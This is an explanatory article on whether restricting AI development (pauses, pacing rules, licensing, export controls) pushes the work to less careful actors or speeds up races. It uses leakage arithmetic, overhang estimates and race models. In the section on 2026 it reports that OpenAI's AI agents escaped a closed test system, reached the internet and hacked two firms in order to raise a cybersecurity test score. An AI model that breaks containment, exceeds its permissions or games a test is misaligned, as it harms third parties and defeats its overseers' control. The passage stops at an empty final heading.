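# Do AI restrictions push development to less careful actors or speed up races?

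## The argument against restricting AI development, and what it assumes

A restriction on AI development is any measure that limits who may develop advanced artificial intelligence, how fast, or with what inputs. People who favour restrictions expect the most capable AI systems to become dangerous before anyone knows how to keep them under control. The most common objection is that a restriction rarely reaches everyone. Critics argue that it stops the developers who obey it, and the work moves to a rival state, a country with laxer rules or a secret programme, where people take less care. They conclude that the restriction increases the total danger.

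### Three kinds of restriction

A pause stops the training of more capable models, either for a set time or until whoever imposed it judges that continuing is safe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, but no such pause followed. A pacing rule slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it, for example by making a company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Both apply only to frontier developers within the rule-maker's reach. Frontier developers are organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Unilateral restraint means that one company or country slows down while its rivals remain free to continue.

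Under a licensing rule, a developer needs official permission before it trains, uses or sells a powerful model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to this in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the rule would cover models above a threshold of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI). Outside testers would check each model for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and the government could block an unsafe release. Amodei modelled the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A licensing rule binds companies that operate in the country, and also foreign companies if the law covers what they sell there. According to *‘All Together Now’ in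 AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government already took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June.

An export control restricts sellers at home in order to slow developers abroad. The United States introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, describes their aim as slowing China's progress. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, described access to such chips and tools as the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Export controls don't require careful developers at home to stop, so the objection to them is instead that the target country may replace foreign technology with its own, a process known as indigenization, and become harder to hold back later.

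Supporters of restrictions mostly worry about two catastrophes. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by such a system, or something broadly similar, at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built it fairly soon and in much the way they were then working. (Karnofsky was at the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president.) The other is misuse, in which somebody uses an AI model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Either could cross borders, so a country that stops its own developers is still exposed to whatever developers elsewhere build. That is why it matters so much where the work goes.

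### The objection in four premises

Spelled out, the objection looks like this:

1. The restriction binds only some of the developers who could do the work.
2. Developers it does not bind take up the work, or speed up their own.
3. Those developers are less careful than the ones who stopped.
4. The danger they add is greater than the danger the restriction removes.

All four premises must hold for the conclusion to follow, and each has to be judged on different evidence. Premise 1 is true of nearly every national law and of every promise by a single company. It is false when a rule binds every competitor in the group, but then much depends on whether a member could run a programme undetected.

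Premise 2 concerns leakage, the share of restricted work that actors outside the restriction's reach take up. The evidence comes from how rival companies react when one of them slows down, how closely Chinese laboratories follow American ones, what China's chip industry did under US export controls, and whether companies have moved to escape AI laws. Leakage can also be negative, because followers who depend on the leader's published methods, or on copying its models, may slow down when the leader does.

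Testing premise 3 requires evidence about the safety practices of the particular developers who would gain from a restriction, and knowing that they are foreign is not enough. Premise 4 compares the risk added by work that moves elsewhere with the risk that the restriction removes. The comparison must include side effects such as a more hostile rivalry between states, or an overhang, which is unused compute or knowledge that builds up during a restriction and allows a jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

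Politicians often use a version of this argument that doesn't need premise 3. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). That fear has little to do with carelessness, since China would still hold the power if it built powerful AI safely. So the "danger" in premise 4 covers both accidents and a rival's dominance, and a restriction could lower one while raising the other.

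### The argument from 2023 to Bostrom's list

Karnofsky makes this argument hesitantly. He wrote that if the decision were his alone, the world would pause at once, but he worried that campaigners might get only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while others continued, and many researchers might move to wherever they could carry on. A ban might cover large training runs but not work on algorithms or hardware, so that progress after the ban came faster than ever. A badly drafted rule might also create what he called an "honor system", in which the people most concerned about the risks drop out of AI development and the less concerned race ahead.

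The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued the same year, with much less hesitation, that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Belrose wanted readers to judge not an ideal pause but the one governments would really adopt, which Belrose expected to be national and to leave out hardware. Under such a pause, illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. The least safety-minded researchers would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. Governments of those countries would see an opportunity and encourage investment. Meanwhile, researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on.

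Karnofsky reaches premise 3 by predicting that cautious developers would leave the field, while Belrose predicts that reckless ones would move to other jurisdictions. Neither had an actual AI pause to cite as evidence. Belrose also assumed that countries outside the pause would go on improving AI at a "somewhat reduced pace". Taken at face value, that is closer to negative leakage than to a surge, so the argument depends heavily on developers there being less careful and on what happens when the pause ends. A worldwide pause would avoid the leakage, but Belrose opposed that too, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it could bring permanent global tyranny.

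*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives a longer list of ways a pause could go wrong. It might drive work underground or towards less scrupulous actors, a national-security exemption might move work into the military, and parties to a treaty might cheat. Several other dangers don't involve rivals. A pause might come too early and discredit the idea, a temporary ban might become permanent, or the economy might fall into recession. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Bostrom finds that for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He does not offer the analysis as a policy recommendation, a caveat repeated in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*.

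Defenders of a pause reply that many of these items describe a failed pause. They say a successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms, and would last until there was a consensus on lifting it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the goal itself is mistaken, but a weaker one to Belrose, whose main point was that governments would not pass that kind of pause.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

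For three years this was mostly an argument among people who thought no government or company would slow down anyway. Then on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test system, reached the internet and hacked at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

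A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Within a day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including senior executives. The signers asked for the "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), not for a slowdown. That option is of little use if nobody can check whether the others are slowing down too. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the science of such checks as nascent.

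### Amodei's version: slow down, but keep the lead

Amodei's position changed during the year. In January, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going whatever companies in democracies agreed. By September he was asking the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in the OpenAI incident could do catastrophic damage.

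He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, so the extra months would have been of little use. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, he argued. If he is right, Belrose's complaint about researchers stuck with GPT-4 is now much weaker.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators can verify safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian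 ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes and attacks in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed further, the Chinese projects would pull ahead, "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and perhaps dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks. He restated the limit in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run.

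Amodei therefore accepts premises 1 to 3 as far as China is concerned and treats the American lead as time to use for safety work. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Making up the difference requires an agreement with China or export controls that lengthen the lead, and Amodei wants both.

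Amodei's critics come from different sides. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but calls the claim that a lead in AI models would bring military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns in one part of the essay that AI could escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that it will obey states. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the attack on racing but distrusts Amodei, whose company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed outright, while Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. President Trump indicated that he was not interested.

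### The case for slowing down anyway

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so using the lead carefully cannot be enough. He likes Amodei's November proposal of a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. But his group's modelling suggests that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, with high uncertainty.

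If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. So he too accepts the objection to an indefinite unilateral pause, but he rejects it as an argument against a temporary one.

Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion despite his worries about partial pauses. He thought a US law against training runs above the scale of the best models of the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, no progress yet on international enforcement and no limits on hardware. He reasoned that it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. His support depended on broad public backing and an implicit intention to keep the ban until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks, and he had very low confidence in the whole judgement. He expected harm from a pause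 by executive order that was patchily enforced and likely to end when the other party took power, so his view depended more on the form of the restriction than on whether it applied internationally.

Most campaigners instead want a pause that begins only when the main powers agree to it. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter repeatedly proposes a treaty with China, and the opponent keeps responding as if the proposal were unilateral. The supporter cites the activist group PauseAI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country falls behind by stopping. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!", the supporter protests. That is a fair description of the main campaign, though Lifland's proposal shows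 that a few people do want a unilateral pause, at least as a first step.

An agreement of this kind removes premise 1, provided that China signs and complies. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think this stance could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The supporter in the dialogue is more hopeful, arguing that China has the stronger incentive to stop the race because it is behind. By contrast, Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that because China is behind, its leaders will refuse any pacing deal that keeps the country permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

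## When moved work adds more risk than the restriction removes

Critics tend to describe everything that might go wrong with a partial restriction as AI work "going elsewhere". This phrase covers at least five different effects, and a policy that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

### Five effects

In the simplest case, the work moves to another country. Belrose predicts that under a pause, laboratories would rent computing power abroad and researchers would join companies in countries that had not paused.

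Substitution is slower than relocation and doesn't require existing work to move. A country that can no longer buy the best American chips pays its own firms to design and make them, as China is doing under US export controls.

A restriction may also bind only cautious developers, because they volunteered or because only they obey it. Gould and Bostock note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version of the waiting period Amodei proposed. If no rival does the same, the developers still going at full speed are, on average, less careful than before. But if those developers carry on exactly as they did before, the total amount of dangerous work still falls. Selective compliance does harm only if something else changes too, for instance if customers and staff move to less careful companies, or if the careful company stops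 producing safety research that the others used.

Developers the restriction does not cover might also speed up. A lab that sees the leader pause may decide it can now win the race, and skip two months of safety testing to release its model first.

The last effect, an overhang, could occur without a rival, even after a worldwide pause that everybody obeyed. During a two-year ban on large training runs, chipmakers might keep selling chips and researchers might keep finding better methods. When the ban ended, a company could jump several generations of models in one step.

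### Leakage, a concept from climate policy

Economists have studied a similar problem for years. If one country puts a price on carbon emissions, its steel industry may lose business to countries that don't. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, define carbon leakage as the change in emissions that a country or region's climate policy causes outside its borders. Researchers usually express it as a fraction of the cut at home. If a country emits 100 tonnes less and the rest of the world emits 27 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 27 per cent, which is the average Chen and colleagues found across 25 modelling studies. Individual estimates ranged from −8 to 90 per cent.

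Estimates from actual trade are lower. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, puts median leakage at around 3 per cent and average leakage at 14 per cent, based on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Small open economies and industries such as basic metals had much higher rates.

Leakage also depends on which countries join. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowered leakage by nearly five percentage points. They cite an estimate by Paroussos and colleagues (2015) that one form of leakage from European climate policy, the loss of business to cheaper competitors, would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China took part. If AI is similar, whether one or two leading countries join would matter far more than the total number of signatories.

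Negative leakage means that emissions elsewhere fall too. Fullerton, Karney and Baylis showed that this could happen when an industry that pays a higher carbon tax replaces fuel with capital equipment. That leaves less capital for other industries, so they shrink and emit less. But *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2013) found that in every case of negative leakage in its model, the tax also made people worse off, before counting the benefit of lower emissions.

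In AI, negative leakage would happen through diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leading developer to its followers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal. They would also have weaker American models to use for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

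An AI restriction might backfire even if much less than 100 per cent of the work moves elsewhere, because the danger of the work depends on who does it. Carbon leakage is different because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so any leakage below 100 per cent still leaves the climate better off.

### The break-even point

Suppose a restriction makes the developers it binds cut their activity by an amount A, and each unit of that activity carried a danger h. A share L of the lost activity reappears among other developers, whose work carries a danger of k per unit. The restriction has removed a danger of Ah and added ALk, so:

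Change in total danger = A(Lk − h)

Danger therefore rises only if L is greater than h/k. The amount A determines the size of the effect but not its direction, and it can be smaller than a rule's wording suggests because work continues in other ways. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait for new models would delay superintelligence by about four months, since companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

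Suppose the bound developers give up 100 units of work with a danger of 1 each, and the other developers are three times as dangerous. Break-even leakage is then one third. If 20 units move, the restriction removes a danger of 100 and adds 60. If 50 units move, it adds 150, so total danger rises. Leakage would have to exceed 100 per cent to raise total danger if the other developers were as careful as the bound ones, but only 10 per cent if they were ten times as dangerous. If AI work leaked at the average rate in the carbon models, the developers who took it up would have to be about 3.7 times as dangerous for the restriction to backfire. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured h, k or L for AI.

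It also follows that a restriction backfires more easily when the developer it stops is more careful. A very careful developer has a low h, so stopping it removes little danger, and a small amount of leakage is enough to cancel the gain.

Now suppose the unbound developers also speed up, increasing their existing B units of work by a fraction s. This adds a danger of sBk and lowers break-even leakage to h/k − sB/A. If they were doing 50 units and now do 20 per cent more, break-even leakage drops from 33 to 23 per cent. (The ten extra units are left out of L to avoid counting them twice.) Cutting safety work can be worse than going faster, because it makes all of these developers' work more dangerous, including what they were already doing. If their danger per unit also rose from 3 to 3.5, break-even leakage would be only about 11 per cent.

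But rivals may slow down rather than speed up. In the economist Li Gan's model of competing laboratories, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals partly match the slowdown of a laboratory that restrains itself. If the unbound developers in the example slowed by 20 per cent, break-even leakage would rise to 43 per cent.

This arithmetic makes more sense if "danger" means hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has occurred yet, because hazards can be added up and probabilities can't. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 per cent. A bigger problem is that the formula treats danger as proportional to work. A developer two years behind the frontier might do a lot of work and add almost no danger, while a little more work at the frontier could be decisive.

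### Overhang and bounce-back

The formula also leaves out what happens when a restriction ends. Belrose pointed out in 2023 that computing power per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, a ten-year pause that did not restrict hardware development would end with chips offering 16 times as much computing power per dollar, which developers could immediately use for training.

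That year Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, discussed a pause by the United States alone in an online exchange about responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise to hold back if their safeguards fall behind their models' abilities. He thought such a pause would slow AI materially, but that faster growth afterwards would recover much of the lost time. He considered it an open question whether that growth would recover 10, 50 or 90 per cent of it. After a one-year pause, a 10 per cent recovery would leave a lasting delay of almost eleven months, and a 90 per cent recovery about five weeks.

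Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to calculate whether moved work adds more risk than a restriction removes. The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, which is an assumption and not an estimate. Compute doubles every six months even if a laboratory isn't training anything, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A laboratory that pauses for the first 12 months therefore restarts at double its original speed and finishes only 5.2 months late, having made up more than half of the lost time.

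The same equations give very different results for other pauses. If the 12-month pause starts in month 15, when progress is much faster, the laboratory finishes about 10.6 months late, a bounce-back of only 12 per cent. If the whole period would have taken 36 months at full speed, a pause at the beginning leaves a delay of two months, a bounce-back of 83 per cent. One model can therefore produce nearly all of Christiano's range, depending on when the pause happens. Gan also assumes that compute grows regardless of the pause. If a pause discouraged companies from buying chips, less of the delay would disappear.

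Losing part of the delay makes a pause less useful, but the pause is harmful only if fast catch-up is more dangerous than the same progress at a normal speed. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. On those assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing about safety in the meantime, because the laboratory later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. If researchers again learn nothing, a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability. Gan acknowledges that even the early pause could add risk if the danger of training rose more than in proportion to its speed, which is what people who worry about an overhang fear. The AI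 Futures Project, which favours pacing, has the same concern about international agreements and describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved.

Defenders of a pause reply that even if the delay vanishes, the safety knowledge that researchers gained during it remains. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual pace reduces the hazard of every later AI model by almost two thirds. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 per cent, a well-timed 12-month pause lowers it by 55 percentage points when the freed compute goes to safety research, but by only 12 points when all of it goes to serving customers. The 55-point reduction shrinks to 42 points if half of what researchers learn becomes useless as models advance. Nobody knows how productive safety research really is, and if it is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes,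 the reduction is only 21 points.

In 2023, Christiano was ambivalent about a pause, partly because he thought a year of pause then was worth much less than a year of pause later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was warning that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

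### Two hard cases

Some restrictions delay everyone and still shrink the careful developer's lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader through diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower slows too and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. This is negative leakage, since the follower does less than it otherwise would. Premise 2 of the objection is therefore false in this case, but a critic could still be right about the danger, because the less careful country might now be first to reach the most dangerous stage.

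In Gan's scenario, the timing of the delay largely determines whether the danger rises. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for the first 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability falls to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a joint pause. But a monthly ceiling on risk, or a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, raises the global probability while lowering the leader's own. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. The low figures for pauses also assume, generously, that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7 per cent with that assumption, but the probability is 79 per cent without it.

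An export control that slows a rival now but makes it self-sufficient later is hard to judge for another reason. The control targets the developer that its supporters consider more dangerous, and that same developer does any work that comes back, so h and k are equal. As long as domestic chips replace only some of the missing foreign ones, the danger from that rival falls. Critics are concerned about the years after that. Suppose the control reduces the rival's work by 30 units a year for five years, and from then on its new chip industry allows it to do 10 units a year more than if it had kept buying abroad. The rival would need another 15 years to make up the lost work.

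Whether such a control is worthwhile therefore depends on when AI is likely to be most dangerous. Anthropic, which supports the controls, presents the choice as two scenarios for 2028 and urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chinese self-sufficiency in the late 2030s hardly matters on such a short horizon, but it matters a lot if the most dangerous systems arrive around then. China would have more chips, and the United States could no longer threaten to cut off the supply or offer to restore it in return for a joint slowdown.

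## How rival companies respond when one company slows down

If one AI company slows down alone, its rivals could ignore it, relax because a competitor has dropped back, or speed up to take its place. Premise 2 of the objection depends on which of these happens. Researchers have tried to predict the reaction with mathematical models and an experiment. In 2026, a few companies did slow down a little.

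### When care costs speed

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Taking care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of care. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

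Every team most wants to win safely, and a disaster is the worst outcome for all of them. A rival's safe victory is as good as winning if there is no enmity between the teams, but it gets worse as enmity increases, and at full enmity it is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team chooses a care level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is the range of skill among the teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, it is 75 per cent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both take complete care and the risk disappears.

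Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. In a model of two hostile teams, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when the teams know each other's skill, because the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead allows. Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead follows the same logic.

Under the same assumptions, a rival would respond to restraint by taking more care itself. Suppose one of the two hostile teams publicly commits to complete care, and neither team knows its own skill. The other team could guarantee victory by taking no care, but that would also guarantee a disaster. Its best choice is to raise its care from 0.5 to about 0.82, which still gives it a two-in-three chance of winning and cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to about 12 per cent.

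This is the opposite of what the objection predicts, but it happens only if the rival fears a disaster and knows that cutting corners makes one more likely. A company that believes its AI is safe anyway has no such reason to take more care.

### Three companies and a shared danger

Teams in the 2016 model make a single choice and then find out who won. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, development takes many months and the danger builds up over that time. Gan adds competitors to the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which has an 18-month period of rapid progress called the takeoff.

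At full speed, each company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. Research compute has diminishing returns and keeps growing, so a company that halves its research share finishes only about four months later, in month 22 instead of month 18. AI also helps with the research, and by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast. A company at full speed therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to reach the top. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last three months.

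The hazard at any moment is:

Hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The danger of having a model as capable as the current one is h, the danger of each further gain in capability is k, and the safety knowledge researchers have accumulated is S. Gan sets the scale so that racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of every company.

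The companies also compete for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

To see why the companies go so fast, consider what each gains from one more month of delay. At full speed, an extra month would remove 0.083 from the cumulative hazard. If the three companies decided together, they would accept any month of delay that removed more than 0.0025, which is the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A company deciding alone needs a much larger reduction:

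Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by three because all three companies would lose everything in a catastrophe, while each considers only its own loss. The rest comes from the prize, which would not matter in a joint decision because one of the three wins it however slowly they all go.

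The best common rule for the three companies would cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, which is close to a pause. The takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. The companies would complete the takeoff only because their compute keeps doubling, reaching almost 3,000 times the starting amount after 69 months.

If just one company slows to that pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the common rule's gain. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of a smaller gain:

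| Research share of the restrained company | Research share of its two rivals | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt the same limit | Fraction of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

### Could one company's restraint backfire?

Most of the drop from 75 to 57 per cent comes from the restrained company's own slowdown. On Gan's figures, the probability would be about 61 per cent if both rivals carried on as before. If both instead did as much research as they could, using 95 per cent of their compute, it would be about 68 per cent, still lower than if nobody had slowed down.

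So in this model, rivals can't cancel the benefit just by speeding up. Even with both rivals at full speed, restraint would raise the total danger only if each of them were more than about 2.2 times as dangerous as the company that slowed. Gan treats all three companies as equally dangerous, so the model provides no evidence about premise 3, that the developers who continue are less careful.

Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. When one of three companies drops back, each of the other two becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down. But the contest between those two is now closer to even, so a month's head start makes a bigger difference to who wins, which gives each of them a reason to speed up.

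When one of three companies slows down slightly, the two effects cancel exactly if the prize is worth three times the rest of each company's business, which is the value Gan chose. If the prize were smaller, rivals would speed up. With four companies, rivals would slow down only if the prize were worth more than eight times the rest of each company's business, while with two companies the rival always slows down. A larger slowdown does slow the rivals in Gan's scenario, as the table shows, but nobody knows how valuable the prize is.

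Gan also ran the model with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A shared rule lowers the probability to 3.8 per cent. If only one company adopted that rule's pace and its rivals did not react, the probability would fall to about 18.5 per cent. The companies still race, but their private interests conflict less with the industry's. A company deciding alone demands about seven times as much danger removed per month as the three would together, down from 33 times.

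Gan acknowledges the model's limits. Each company chooses what share of its compute to put into research and keeps that share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot respond to a rival's moves month by month. Safety spending is fixed, and companies ignore the money they earn from customers during the takeoff. Gan also did not measure the strength of the contest, but assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research and calculated how much arriving early would have to matter for them to do so. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest would make them put half their compute into research.

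A more basic assumption is that researchers learn about safety over time. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to the danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies in Gan's scenario.

Newer work supports Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about extra teams fairly well. In Gan's model, two racing companies put 11 per cent of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four companies, research rises to the maximum of 95 per cent and the probability of catastrophe to 81 per cent. Gan also summarises a result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources towards speed. If this is right, a company that leaves the race might make its remaining competitors hurry less, even if they take on its staff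 and chips.

The models disagree more about whether companies' knowledge of each other makes a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), again in Gan's summary, studied two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They found that the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and that holding back is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's capabilities. In the 2016 model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous. This is probably because teams that choose only once can use such knowledge to decide how many corners to cut, whereas firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

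Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company publishes its capability discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals too.

### People playing the race

These models assume that companies calculate their best move. To see what people do, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round of a race. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. This chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds,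 and each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after these null results, so it needs repeating in a new experiment.

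That analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players imitated each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Being ahead or behind had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left a player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead went with slightly more risk-taking. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

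Taken at face value, these results are mildly encouraging about how rivals would respond. When a company slows down, its competitors see an example of caution and are further ahead, and both tended to make players in the experiment more careful. But the company that slowed down has fallen behind and may be tempted to give up its restraint. Players who won had also chosen Unsafe more often, on average, than players who lost.

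The players in this game faced a very different situation from a frontier developer, though. Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk, so nobody could cause a catastrophe for everyone, and the players had no investors or customers to answer to.

### Slowdowns in 2026

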